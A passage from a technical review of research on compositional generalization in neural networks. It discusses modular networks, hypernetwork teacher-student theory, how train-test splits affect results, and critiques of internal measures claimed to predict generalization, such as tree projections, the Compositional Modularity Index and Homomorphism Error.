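where *n* is the number of features, *k* is how many copies of the identifier the input contains and *r* is the strength of each copy. Jarvis and colleagues illustrate their theory with *n* = 3, *k* = 3 and *r* = 1, for which the features supply 8/11 of the output, or about 73%.

Their definition counts this as a failure, but it doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. If one object is missing from training in this example, the network's output for its turns is about 0.63 instead of the correct value of 1, which is too weak but still indicates the correct turn. The theory therefore shows when a network relies only on the right inputs, which is a stricter requirement than getting a new combination right.

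The main condition is that the modules separate the compositional structure perfectly from everything else, in both the inputs and the outputs. This is hard to achieve with realistic data. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module meant to detect red. If many of the red training images contain a Ferrari logo, the module can learn to use the logo as well, which would make it less useful for finding a red ball.

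They also tested a nonlinear network on images of three handwritten digits side by side. The network had to identify each digit and classify the whole number as one of 1,000 possibilities. An ordinary convolutional network made substantial errors on the digits in new images. A network with two separate halves, one for the digits and one for the whole number, made almost none. Dividing the outputs was enough here even though both halves received the whole image, possibly because the image contained nothing as easy to use as an identifier.

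### Two attempts at a Gaussian

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, gave a network perfectly separated inputs and found that it still failed. The network has to draw a blurred spot, or "bump", at the position (*x*, *y*) in a square image. The brightness of the pixel at (*i*, *j*) is a two-dimensional Gaussian, which can be written as a product:

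exp(−((*i* − *x*)² + (*j* − *y*)²) / 2σ²) = exp(−(*i* − *x*)² / 2σ²) × exp(−(*j* − *y*)² / 2σ²).

The first factor is a vertical stripe at *x* and the second is a horizontal stripe at *y*, so a network could place a bump anywhere by making two stripes and multiplying them.

The training images included every value of *x* and every value of *y*, but no bumps in one square region. Separate input neurons encoded the two coordinates. When the researchers asked for a bump in the missing region, the network drew several bumps in the wrong places. It had blended training images that had the requested *x* with others that had the requested *y*. Measurements at each layer showed that the network gradually mixed the two coordinates as it expanded them into an image.

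In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, by three of the same researchers, the network with separate channels succeeded on a related task. Here the network only has to compute the value of

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = exp(−(*x*₁² + *x*₂²) / 2σ²).

The training points came from the two quadrants where *x*₁ and *x*₂ have the same sign, and the test points came from the other two. The fully connected comparison network had the same number of units and hidden layers as the modular network.

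| | Drawing a bump | Computing a value |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | separate neurons for *x* and *y* | separate numbers *x*₁ and *x*₂ |
| Output | a whole image | one number |
| Fails on new combinations | a standard image-generating network | fully connected and bottleneck networks |
| Succeeds | separate embeddings with penalties that favour stripes | a separate channel for each input |

The two results are consistent, because the fully connected network also received its inputs separately and failed, as the image-generating network did. The channels helped because they kept *x*₁ and *x*₂ apart during the first stage of processing, so each channel had to compute something useful from its own input. Separate inputs alone don't prevent later layers from mixing the two.

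Drawing an image is also harder, because the network has to turn each coordinate into a pattern across many pixels without losing the separation. Liang and colleagues gave every value of *x* and every value of *y* its own image-sized embedding, but the network still made large errors in the missing region. They then added penalties that favoured simple, uniform patterns. A vertical stripe is one of the simplest, since every row of the image is the same. With these penalties, the embeddings became striped and the network drew bumps correctly in the missing region. Training on pictures of single stripes also worked, without any change to the architecture.

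A network with the right modules can still learn the wrong function. In rare runs, the network with two channels fitted the training quadrants but failed on the others. In a simplified version of this solution, each channel computes *x*² and gives it the sign of *x*. The next part of the network adds the two results, removes the sign of the sum and applies the exponential. This gives the right answer when both inputs have the same sign. But suppose *x*₁ = 0.5, *x*₂ = −0.5 and σ = 0.5. The correct value is e^(−1), or about 0.37. This solution adds 0.25 and −0.25 to get 0, so it outputs 1. The correct and incorrect solutions both have one module per input and fit the training data equally well.

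### Modules that develop from noise

The same paper also tries to obtain modules without building them in. A fully connected network has to learn four different functions, each of which depends on only one of the network's four inputs. The network could keep the inputs apart, but with ordinary training it usually mixes them in early layers and separates them again later.

The researchers added random noise to each neuron's activity *h* during training, with a variance of σ²|*h*|^α. In a network with one hidden layer, this noise increases the expected squared error by

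σ² Σ *w*²|*h*|^α,

where the sum runs over every connection from a hidden neuron to an output, *w* is the connection's weight and *h* is the activity of the neuron it comes from. If α is 0, every neuron has equally strong noise and only the squared weights matter. This is the same as weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, and it does not favour separate pathways because mixed signals need not cost any more.

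If α is 1 or 2, more active neurons have stronger noise. An output that should depend only on *x*₁ may also receive signals from neurons that respond to *x*₂. These signals may cancel each other out, but their noise does not, so the network can reduce its error by removing the connections. In the experiments, noise of this kind produced four separate pathways, while noise of constant strength did not. A similar expression, summed over all layers and used as a penalty, had the same effect without any noise.

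The drawback is that learning the right division takes a lot of data. To learn that an output does not depend on *x*₂, the network needs training points that are close together but have different values of *x*₂. If *m* points are enough to cover the range of one input, the number required for *D* inputs grows roughly as *D* × *m*^*D*. With *m* = 10, this is 200 points for two inputs and 40,000 for four, ignoring constant factors. A network given the right division from the start could in principle learn from about ten points.

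This makes the penalty difficult to use for compositional generalization. By the time it has produced modules, the training data may already cover the possible combinations so densely that few are really new. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, networks trained with the penalty withstood noise better once they had become modular. But the test on the missing quadrants used channels that the researchers had built in, with ordinary weight decay instead of the new penalty. It is therefore still unknown whether modules produced by the penalty would generalize in the same way.

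### What the designer supplies

Unlike a correlation, an intervention can show that modules cause better generalization. In the comparisons with a Gaussian function, the networks received the same data and none had an advantage from pretraining, so the difference in their results must come from the wiring.

But the researchers had matched that wiring to the task. D'Amario and colleagues likewise supplied both the groups and the sequence of steps, and Mittal and colleagues' best system was given the correct module for every rule. These experiments measure the combined benefit of having modules and being given the way to divide the task.

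An experimenter could separate the two by comparing networks that are equally modular but divided differently. The theory of Jarvis and colleagues already covers one such case, in which the module responsible for the turns also has to produce some of the memorized behaviours. The network then loses the advantage of being divided and behaves like an undivided one. Moving a few outputs from one module to the other can therefore determine whether a two-module network generalizes systematically.

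This limits what we can learn about prediction from built-in modules. A researcher who finds modules in a trained network would also have to know whether they divide the task correctly. That is easy to check for a Gaussian, whose formula is known, but nobody has a formula for most tasks that people train large networks on.

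## How training data decides whether modules recombine

A network given only unassigned modules and examples can sometimes learn the right way to divide a task. Whether those modules then work in new combinations depends heavily on which of them appeared together in training. The training data is therefore an alternative to internal structure for predicting compositional generalization. Examining a network's internals can still improve the prediction once the data is known, but the evidence for this is about how networks represent their inputs, not how modular they are.

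### A teacher made of modules

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, used one network, the teacher, to generate tasks for another, the student. The teacher has *M* modules, each of which is a full set of first-layer weights Θ. A task mixes a few of them:

*W* = *z*₁Θ₁ + *z*₂Θ₂ + ... + *z*_*M*Θ_*M*,

where *z* is zero for every module that the task doesn't use. A small network with first-layer weights *W* then computes the answer. A system that generates another network's weights in this way is a hypernetwork.

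The student is also a hypernetwork, but its modules start out random and it never receives *z*. For each task, it gets inputs paired with the teacher's outputs, finds the mixture of its own modules that fits them best, and then adjusts the modules.

The student has identified the teacher's modules if it can reproduce each one with a fixed mixture of its own modules. If the teacher's modules are A and B, a student with the modules A + B and A − B has identified them, because half the sum of its modules is A and half the difference is B. Removing either student module would damage both A and B, so an ablation test would find no specialization, even though the student can combine A and B perfectly.

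Schug and colleagues proved that a student that fits its training tasks perfectly will also solve every new combination if three main conditions hold, along with some technical ones:

- Compositional support: every module occurs in at least one training task.
- Connected support: the training tasks link all the modules, directly or through other modules.
- Matching size: the student has as many modules and hidden neurons as the teacher.

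In this setting, the student generalizes to all combinations if and only if it identifies the modules. The number of combinations it has to train on grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Six modules form 15 pairs, but five pairs are enough to link them all, with three different mixtures of each pair.

### Three modules and two training lists

A small example shows why the links matter. Suppose that each module sets the weights of two hidden neurons:

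| Module | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 1 |

To keep the arithmetic short, let the input always be 1 and the output be the sum of the neurons' squared values. For A + B, the neurons' values are 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 1 = 3, so the output is 16 + 9 = 25.

Now suppose that a student has learned the right weights for every module but has C's two neurons in the opposite order:

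| Task | Correct answer | Student with C reversed |
|---|---|---|
| A + B | 25 | 25 |
| C alone | 17 | 17 |
| B + C | 53 | 41 |
| A + C | 34 | 40 |

If the training tasks are "A + B" and "C alone", they include every module, but neither links C to the others. The student gets both tasks right, so training does not correct it, and it fails on "A + C" and "B + C". It is unlikely to learn the right order of neurons by chance, since even ten neurons have over 3.6 million possible orders.

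If the list is "A + B" and "B + C", the reversed student makes an error in training. The only way to fit both tasks is to put A's neurons in the same order as B's, and C's in the same order as B's. A and C then match each other, and the student gets A + C right without ever practising it. (With three modules, any two pairs share a module, so an unlinked list has to include a module that appears only by itself.)

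The two students have equally separable modules. In both, each module has its own weights and C works perfectly alone. They would get the same score on a measure of specialization, even though only one can combine C with the other modules. The other student's failure resembles the one in CTL++, where two groups of functions used different internal vectors for the same symbol.

### Students with too many neurons

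Linking all the modules isn't enough if the student is too large. Take a teacher with only the first neuron from the example, so that A, B and C have the weights 1, 3 and 4. Schug and colleagues describe a student with three neurons that fits such a teacher in training but doesn't generalize:

| Student's neuron | A | B | C | Its square is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | added |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | added |
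| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | subtracted |

This student correctly computes 4² + 3² − 3² = 16 for A + B and 3² + 7² − 3² = 49 for B + C. But for A + C, it gives 1² + 4² = 17 instead of 5² = 25. One neuron handles A together with B, and another handles C together with B, similar to how the toy detector network has a separate part for each familiar phrase.

In experiments, a little extra capacity helped students learn. But when the tasks only switched modules on or off, the students' modules matched the teacher's noticeably less well once the students had more than eight times as many neurons or twice as many modules as the teacher. Extra capacity did not have this effect when the tasks mixed modules in continuously varying proportions.

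Schug and colleagues then tested the other conditions on harder tasks, with less data per task. Hypernetworks did well on new combinations, while two common methods without built-in modules failed. If one module never occurred in training, the hypernetworks did worse than those methods. The hypernetworks also did poorly when every training task used exactly one module, as in "C alone".

In another experiment, an agent had to collect coloured objects according to hidden preferences. The hypernetworks made more errors on new combinations of preferences when the training combinations formed separate clusters than when about the same number of combinations were linked. So the extra errors came from the missing links rather than from a smaller variety of examples.

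The theory only covers students that fit the training tasks perfectly, and it doesn't guarantee that training will produce one. Built-in modules aren't always necessary for generalizing to new combinations. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained ordinary feedforward networks on similar tasks, usually giving them a description of which modules each task used. With enough training tasks, larger networks consistently did better on new combinations. This seems to contradict the earlier finding about extra neurons, but those students had a different architecture and had to work out from examples which modules a task used.

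Scale did not remove the need for suitable data. Redhardt and colleagues still list connected support as a requirement for these tasks. On visual puzzles, *COGITAO* (2025) found no significant improvement on new combinations when models grew from 1 million to 25 million weights with training examples fixed at 100,000.

### Chains that differ only in name

Pruthi and colleagues trained transformers on chains of operations and varied the data far more finely. Two properties of the train-test split explained much of the variation in accuracy.

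Composition equivalence means that two chains give the same output for every input under consideration. Pruthi and colleagues used a looser criterion to measure how many of the test chains had an equivalent in training. They linked two chains if their outputs matched on at least 1% of 1,000 random strings, then grouped all linked chains together.

The other is module coverage, which describes how similarly the operations are distributed in the training and test data. It compares how often each operation occurs at each position in the chain and how often each pair occurs side by side.

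The experiments used two sets of operations. One had six string operations, such as sorting letters or picking out vowels. The other had six random lookup tables, each of which replaces every letter with another, so that different chains almost never compute the same function. Some versions also added "identity" steps that leave the string unchanged. Direct models learned to give only the final result, while step-by-step models learned to write out every intermediate result too. All of them trained on a random 80% of the chains and faced the other 20% in the test:

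| Operations | Identity steps | Direct models | Step-by-step models |
|---|---|---|---|
| lookup tables | no | 0% | near-perfect |
| lookup tables | yes | near-perfect | near-perfect |
| string operations | no | often high, especially for chains of four to six | near-perfect |
| string operations | yes | near-perfect | near-perfect |

The identity steps make the test much easier than it looks. There are 21 ways to place two lookup tables, in a given order, among seven steps, and all 21 compute the same function. A random split will almost certainly put some of these 21 chains in training, so the model can solve the test chain by matching it to a function it has already learned.

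Pruthi and colleagues isolated this effect by controlling how many test chains had an equivalent in the training data. For chains of six string operations, direct models got 4% right when no test chain had an equivalent in training and 70% when all of them did. But accuracy with no equivalents in training rose to 84% when two chains counted as equivalent only if they agreed on at least 95% of inputs. A test that removed only near-exact duplicates would therefore overstate how well these models compose.

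Coverage affected both kinds of model. For position, Pruthi and colleagues averaged a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, over all the positions in the chain:

*D* = (1/*k*) Σⱼ Σᵢ *P*_test(*i* at *j*) × log(*P*_test(*i* at *j*) / *P*_train(*i* at *j*)),

where *k* is the length of the chain, *i* an operation and *j* a position. If "sort" fills the first position in 90% of training chains and "shift" in the other 10%, and the test reverses these proportions, the first position contributes 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76. If an operation never occurs at some position in training but does in the test, the divergence is infinite.

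Accuracy fell steadily as this number rose, even in step-by-step models. These models also did well on chains of a new length only when that length was close to the training length. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this limit mainly to poorer coverage. Writing out intermediate results turns a new chain into a series of familiar operations, but each operation still has to work in an unfamiliar position. The hint sentences in Kumon and Yanaka's experiment may have helped in a similar way, by showing the model a modifier in a position where it had to work later.

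Equivalence also matters in a larger pretrained model. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-weight language model, to predict the output of computer programs. Its accuracy rose substantially when the training set included other programs for the same functions as the test programs, and only slightly when it didn't. Replacing the function names with random strings didn't change this, so the model wasn't just matching names to answers. But the programs differed in many other ways, and Pruthi and colleagues don't claim that equivalence explains the whole gain.

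### Separate representations that still fail

Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel theory describes what happens when the parts of an input are already neatly represented. A kernel model transforms its input in a fixed way and learns only how to weight the result. It is a simplified model of a neural network whose internal representations hardly change during training. The theory assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as similar to a red square as to a blue circle.

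Their main result is that such a model can only add up values for the components, and the combinations of components, that it has seen. For a familiar input with two components, the output is

*f*(*a*, *b*) = *f*₁(*a*) + *f*₂(*b*) + *f*₁₂(*a*, *b*).

The last term lets the model memorize any training set. A new pair has no such term, so the model can only add *f*₁(*a*) and *f*₂(*b*).

This makes some tasks impossible. Suppose that A and C belong to one group, D and F to another, and the model must give a positive number for two items from the same group and a negative number otherwise. If the pairs below are all new, it needs

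*f*₁(A) + *f*₂(C) > 0 and *f*₁(D) + *f*₂(F) > 0,

*f*₁(A) + *f*₂(F) < 0 and *f*₁(D) + *f*₂(C) < 0.

Adding the two inequalities in each line gives the same four terms, whose sum would have to be both above and below zero. So the model can't learn that A = C from A = B and B = C while also keeping the two groups apart, however clearly it represents each item.

Even tasks that only require addition can go wrong, through what Lippl and Stachenfeld call a memorization leak. During training, the model uses the memorized term *f*₁₂ for part of the answer, and that part is missing for new pairs. When the task is to add two numbers, the theory predicts that the model's answer will be the correct sum multiplied by

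*m* = *pS* / (1 + (*p* − 2)*S*).

Here *p* is how many of the possible numbers occur with every other number in training, and *S* is the share of the representation devoted to each number by itself. If *S* is 0.4, each number gets 40% and the remaining 20% goes to the pair. The model then gives about 4.7 for 3 + 4 when *p* = 1, and 6 when *p* = 3.

Convolutional networks, residual networks and image transformers trained to add the values of pictures made the same kind of error, and their sums were generally closer to correct when they trained on more combinations. The undivided network that Jarvis and colleagues analysed, which relied partly on object identifiers, has a related problem.

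### What an internal measure could add

In most of these experiments, changing the data changed generalization. Testing whether structure adds information requires comparing different networks trained on the same data, which Lippl and Stachenfeld did in another part of their theory.

The model receives an instruction and two features. Each feature has six possible values, three in category 1 and three in category 2. The correct answer is the category of the first feature under instruction 1 and the category of the second under instruction 2. The hardest training set omits every input in which the first feature is in category 2 and the second is in category 1. Of the 27 remaining pairs of feature values, 18 have the answer "category 1" under instruction 1, and 18 have the answer "category 2" under instruction 2. A model can therefore get two thirds of the training examples right from the instruction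 alone and memorize the rest, but this shortcut gives the wrong answer on every omitted input.

With this one training set, some kernel models got every new input right and others got none. The successful ones had representations that encoded pairs of components strongly relative to single components. This relative strength depended on the network's depth and activation function, and it separated success from failure among models trained on the same data. It mattered less when training omitted only 4 of the 36 pairs of features. The instruction then predicted just 9/16 of the training answers, and a much wider range of representations succeeded. The deep image networks also did better than chance on the easier training sets and worse than chance on the hardest.

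However, this measure describes how a representation encodes combinations, not whether a network has modules or reuses them. The same is true of the shared symbol vectors that distinguished successful runs from failed ones in CTL++.

Redhardt and colleagues come closer to testing a measure of task parts. They trained a linear decoder to read from a network's hidden activity which modules a new task used and in what proportions. They compared six ways of describing the task to the network, and both scores below are *R*², for which 1 is perfect:

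| Task description | Decoding the modules | Generalization |
|---|---|---|
| direct list of modules | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| rotated list | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| language | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| invertible neural network | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| shuffled intervals | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| examples only | 0.90 | 0.97 |

All six networks generalized well, so the table can't show whether poor decoding predicts failure. The network that generalized worst also didn't have the lowest decoding score. Redhardt and colleagues also report that the measure correlates with image-generating models' failures to combine known concepts. But concepts that often occur together in training images might be easier both to decode and to combine, which could explain the correlation.

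Decoding is also a fairly weak requirement. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) contrasts it with linear factorization, in which the vector for a red circle is the sum of a vector for "red" and a vector for "circle". If a representation has this form, training on just two combinations for each colour and each shape can be enough to classify all the others. Without it, a decoder may need training on every pairing. In the paper's controlled experiments, training on a wider range of combinations produced this structure, while more data alone did not drive generalization.

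If training on more combinations always produced the same structure, measuring that structure would explain why a network generalizes but wouldn't improve a prediction made from the data. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which presents a theory of language-model reasoning, makes a distinction that could help here. It distinguishes whether training recovers reusable modules from whether those modules then recombine correctly. The student with C reversed passes a test of whether C works alone, but its modules don't recombine correctly.

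No study seems to have tested whether a measure of modularity improves predictions once the training combinations are known. An experimenter could train many networks on each of several training sets and predict their accuracy from shared equivalents, coverage and the links between modules. The experimenter could then check whether adding measures of specialization and reuse improves predictions for held-out networks, especially among networks with the same training set. Even an internal measure that failed this test could be useful for large language models, because it might reveal something about training data that is mostly unknown outside the developer.

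## Internal measures said to predict compositional generalization

Several researchers claim to have found internal measures that predict compositional generalization. Such measures appeal partly because ordinary tests look only at a model's outputs. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) also points out this limitation. The measures discussed here mostly give higher scores to networks that treat a part of the input the same way in different contexts. None of them measures how separate the network's parts are, even though one is called a "modularity index", so much of the apparent conflict with the weight-mask studies disappears. However, the evidence that the measures predict anything is weaker than the reported correlations suggest.

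### Tree projections

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced the earliest of these measures in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*. They asked whether transformers process a sentence by following a grammar tree, combining words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. If they do, the representation of "red apples" depends only on those two words.

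They therefore measure how much a phrase's representation changes when the model can't use the words around it. For a phrase *p* in a sentence *S*, they compute

SCI(*S*, *p*) = *d*(*v*, *ṽ*).

Here *v* is the sum of the final vectors of the words in the phrase when the model reads the whole sentence, and *ṽ* is the same sum when a mask stops these words from attending to anything outside the phrase. The distance *d* is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction. SCI stands for "span contextual invariance", but a lower value means the phrase is more invariant.

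Murty and colleagues compute this distance for every run of consecutive words and find the tree whose phrases have the lowest total distance. The model's tree score is the average total for random trees minus the total for this tree. For example, the sentence "red apples rot" has two possible trees, one with the phrase "red apples" and one with "apples rot". The single words and the full sentence belong to both trees, so their distances cancel out. If the distance is 0.1 for "red apples" and 0.4 for "apples rot", the average for the two trees is 0.25 and the lower total is 0.1, so the score is 0.15. A model that ignored context would have a distance of 0 for both phrases and a score of 0, because both trees would have the same total.

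They also prove that the total distance for the best trees is an upper limit on the error of the best tree-structured imitation of the transformer. But the proof lets the imitation be large enough to store the right vector for every phrase, so it could be a lookup table with no general rule for combining two parts. A high tree score is therefore evidence that "red apples" has a stable representation across sentences, but not that the model builds "red apples" and "green apples" in the same way.

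### Tree scores and new combinations

One of the three datasets was COGS, the sentence-parsing dataset on which Kim and colleagues tested new words. It has 24,115 training sentences and a separate test set of 21,000 sentences with new combinations. A model has to turn "The ball was found", for example, into

ball(*x*₁) AND find.theme(*x*₃, *x*₁),

where the numbers are word positions, counted from zero, and "theme" marks the ball as the thing found. The other datasets were GeoQuery, with only 434 training questions about US geography, and a modified version of the string-editing dataset PCFG SET.

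Murty and colleagues trained eight transformers of different depths on these datasets, and seven became more tree-like during training. Their trees did not always resemble the correct ones. On COGS, the trees' agreement with the correct grammar was 75.6%, barely above the 75.2% for a trivial method that always groups words from the right. On GeoQuery it was 48.0%, below the trivial method's 69.7%.

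To test whether their internal measures predict generalization, Murty and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer five times each on COGS and GeoQuery and measured it at regular checkpoints. Both the tree score and the trees' agreement with grammar correlated better with accuracy on new combinations than in-distribution accuracy did. Researchers would normally use in-distribution accuracy, so an internal measure is useful only if it predicts better. They left out the string-editing dataset because in-distribution accuracy already predicted accuracy on new combinations perfectly there.

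Each dataset had only five runs, with about 100 checkpoints per run, and neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same network. On COGS, the tree score and accuracy on new combinations both tend to rise during training, so the number of training steps might also have predicted accuracy. This is less of a concern on GeoQuery, where the four-layer transformer was the only network that did not become steadily more tree-like.

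Murty and colleagues suggest using the tree score to choose between checkpoints with similar in-distribution accuracy. Their correlations don't test this use directly, since they cover all checkpoints, including early ones that do badly on everything. The method also uses some grammatical knowledge in practice, because the mask can begin at different layers and Murty and colleagues chose the layer that gave the most grammatical trees.

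### The Compositional Modularity Index

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi make the most direct claim in *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*. They report a correlation of 0.94 between their Compositional Modularity Index (CMI) and accuracy on out-of-distribution combinations. The machine-learning conference ICML lists the abstract on its website without naming a track. The paper is probably from ICML's *2nd Workshop on Compositional Learning*, held in July 2026, but this is a guess based on its subject. Workshops usually review papers less strictly than the main conference does.

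CMI is a single number that measures how consistently a network's intermediate representations respond when one component of the input changes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi estimate it by activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run of a network into another and measures the effect. On SCAN, for example, an experimenter could run a network on "run twice" and "walk twice", then copy the activation for the verb from the first run into the second. If the output changes from WALK WALK to RUN RUN, that activation carries the verb. The experimenter would repeat this with other pairs, such as "run left" and "walk left". In a consistent network, swapping the verbs has the same effect whatever the other words are.

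A consistent network can still get a low score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account, gives three possible reasons: the copied activation may be incompatible with its new context, the network may have redundant circuits, or the behaviour may be distributed across several activations. For instance, if a network has two routes for the verb, patching only one could leave the output at WALK WALK. The account recommends combining patching with ablation and with controls that patch unrelated activations.

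### What the bound can guarantee

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also prove a bound. If a network's CMI on its training data is at least *M*₀, then

gap on new combinations ≤ ordinary gap + *O*(1 − *M*₀) + statistical terms.

The ordinary gap is how much worse the network does on fresh examples that resemble its training data. The *O* stands for an unspecified constant multiple. With a CMI of 0.9, 1 − *M*₀ is 0.1. If the constant is 1, new combinations add at most 10 percentage points of error, but if it is 10, they can add 100 points and the bound is uninformative. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi describe the bound as tight to a constant factor, meaning no proof could improve it by more than a constant multiple.

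A bound of this kind also needs an assumption about the training data. In SCAN's "jump" split, for example, "jump" appears in training only by itself. The training commands can show that exchanging "walk" for "run" has the same effect with "twice", "left" and every other word, but they can't show this for exchanging "walk" for "jump". A network could therefore have a CMI close to 1 on its training data and fail on every combination with "jump". Requiring every component to occur in enough contexts would exclude this case. The condition of linked training combinations in the theory of Schug and colleagues has a similar role.

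*When Does Composition Compose?*, a companion abstract by Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and Shastry, describes a stronger result, a safety guarantee that one can compute from "primitive-level data alone", without observing any new combination. If this means data about individual parts, the student network with module C reversed is a counterexample, because its modules all work alone, unless the guarantee's assumptions rule it out.

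There is also evidence that two networks can process familiar inputs in the same way but differ on new ones. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* compared transformers before and after grokking, an improvement on unseen cases that comes long after a network has memorized its training examples. Both followed identical internal paths on familiar questions that require chaining two facts, so a measure based only on those paths would give them the same score. The study also found that forming such a path and reaching high accuracy on unseen cases can occur independently, depending on the training data.

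### How many networks are behind the correlation of 0.94?

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi tested four architectures on SCAN and COGS: a standard transformer, a Universal Transformer (which applies the same layer repeatedly), a transformer with an added module for relations, and a modular variant. That makes eight pairs of architecture and dataset. But they also report *p* < 10⁻⁶ for the correlation, which eight points can't produce. The usual test for a correlation *r* between *n* pairs of values uses

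*t* = *r*√((*n* − 2) / (1 − *r*²)).

With *r* = 0.94 and *n* = 8, *t* is about 6.7 and *p* is about 0.0005. A *p*-value below one in a million requires at least 14 points. Some architectures must therefore contribute several points on the same dataset, perhaps from repeated training runs, different splits or checkpoints. The test assumes these points are independent, which they may not be, so the tiny *p*-value is a poor guide to how many separate comparisons support the claim.

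A larger problem is that the correlation might come entirely from differences between architectures. Suppose that the four architectures' average CMI and average accuracy lie exactly on a line, and that differences between architectures account for 94% of the variance in each. The overall correlation would be √(0.94 × 0.94) = 0.94, even if CMI and accuracy were unrelated among networks of the same architecture. As in the pretraining example, CMI would not help in choosing between two such networks.

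Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that CMI rises earlier in training in architectures with a stronger bias towards modularity. This could mean that CMI detects something useful, or that the architecture determines both CMI and accuracy. Separate correlations for each architecture would help distinguish these explanations, as would a comparison with in-distribution accuracy like the one in the tree-projection study.

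### Homomorphism Error

An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, start from the idea that a representation should preserve the structure of what it represents. If a network's vector for "walk twice" can be computed from its vector for "walk", the same operation should turn the vector for "run" into the vector for "run twice". In mathematics, a mapping that preserves operations in this way is a homomorphism. For two expressions *e*₁ and *e*₂, An and Du define the error at a given layer as the average of

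*d*(Φ(*e*₁ ∘ *e*₂), Φ(*e*₁) ⋆ Φ(*e*₂)),

where Φ is the network's vector for an expression, ∘ combines two expressions, *d* is a distance such as mean squared error, and ⋆ is an operator that they train to predict the combined vector from the vectors of the parts. They use three types of operator, from a linear map to a small neural network, and average the errors. "Modifier error" applies this to words such as "twice", and "sequence error" to commands joined by a word such as "then".

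They trained small transformers on a simplified version of SCAN and tested them on commands with 5 to 12 verbs, far longer than those in training. This is mainly a test of productivity rather than of new pairings such as "jump twice". The ranges of accuracy in the table cover tests of different lengths:

| Training condition | Accuracy on longer commands | Modifier error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 layers | about 40–60%, with little effect of depth | almost constant |
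| one verb per command | 35–47% | 0.015–0.018 |
| up to two, three or four verbs per command | 40–60% | 0.005–0.007 |
| up to two verbs, no noise | about 47% on average | about 0.002 |
| up to two verbs, 15 noise words | about 42% on average | about 0.012 |

The noise consisted of meaningless words such as "foo", which An and Du inserted at random places in the training commands. They tested every number of noise words from 0 to 15 and fitted curves predicting average accuracy from average modifier error. Quadratic and cubic curves each accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy (*R*² = 0.73). But accuracy varied only between about 42% and 47%, and none of these networks was close to complete success or failure. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether Homomorphism Error could distinguish a network that generalizes from one that doesn't.

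The amount of noise also predicts accuracy better here than the internal measure does. An and Du report that average accuracy fell steadily as they added noise, so the number of noise words alone is enough to rank the conditions correctly. Noise may also affect modifier error and accuracy in unrelated ways. The absolute values of modifier error are hard to use too, because they differ between experiments. Four-layer networks trained without noise on commands of up to two verbs had a modifier error of 0.005–0.007 in one experiment and about 0.002 in another. The two experiments may have averaged over layers differently.

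### A target made from its own inputs

A more basic problem is in the equations. In the version of modifier error that An and Du use for training, the operator receives two vectors, **h**ₑ for the verb and **h**ₘ for the modifier. It has to predict the vector for the combination, which they define as

½(**h**ₑ + **h**ₘ).

The operator can match this target exactly by averaging its two inputs. For example, if the verb's vector is (2, 0) and the modifier's is (0, 4), the target is their average, (1, 2). This holds whatever the network has learned, so an untrained network would pass just as well. Sequence error has the same problem if the operator receives the vectors of both parts, because An and Du define the combined vector as the average of those two vectors.

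The errors An and Du report are small but not zero, presumably because the operators do not learn to average perfectly. If so, the errors depend partly on the size of the vectors. Mean squared error grows with the square of the vectors' size, so making every vector about 2.45 times larger would multiply the error by six, the same increase An and Du found between no noise and 15 noise words. It is unknown whether noise made the vectors larger, but a measure of structure should not depend on their size.

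Other equations in the paper give the operator only the verb's vector, so it has to predict the modifier's vector. This does not necessarily test composition. A network that has not yet combined the two words may have the same vector for "twice" after every verb. The operator can then reach zero error by halving the verb's vector and adding a constant.

In this version, the error may mostly reflect how much the vectors vary between commands. The networks use vectors of 128 numbers, and the dataset has only a few verbs. A linear operator can map a few independent vectors to any targets, so it could fit every verb even if the network handled each one by a separate rule. But it can't fit a vector for "walk twice" that changes between commands while the vector for "walk" stays the same. Random noise words could easily cause such changes.

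Averaging may also be a poor way to represent a phrase. *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* (2026) studied eight language models with 124 million to 8 billion weights, on tasks such as predicting synonyms. Pooling the representations of words within a phrase substantially reduced performance, especially in early and middle layers, and larger models were more sensitive to it. The study concludes that models spread composition across their depth instead of completing it in particular layers. If so, the average of a phrase's vectors at one layer may leave out much of what the model uses.

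### Training with a penalty on the error

An and Du also tested whether reducing modifier error improves generalization. They added a penalty to the usual training error:

total error = prediction error + λ × average modifier error.

The average covers two of the network's four layers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An and Du compared networks trained with and without the penalty, matching them by random seed and amount of noise, and used five seeds. The penalized networks had lower modifier error (*p* = 0.00011), lower sequence error (*p* = 0.001), and higher accuracy on longer commands (*p* = 0.023). An and Du describe the improvement in accuracy as modest.

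This suggests that the penalty helped, but not that it did so by making the representations compositional. Making all the vectors smaller can also reduce the mean squared error, and restricting a network's internal activity can improve generalization for unrelated reasons. A good control would be a second penalty that shrinks the vectors by the same amount without using the pairs of verbs and modifiers. If accuracy rose just as much with that penalty, the homomorphism would not explain the improvement.

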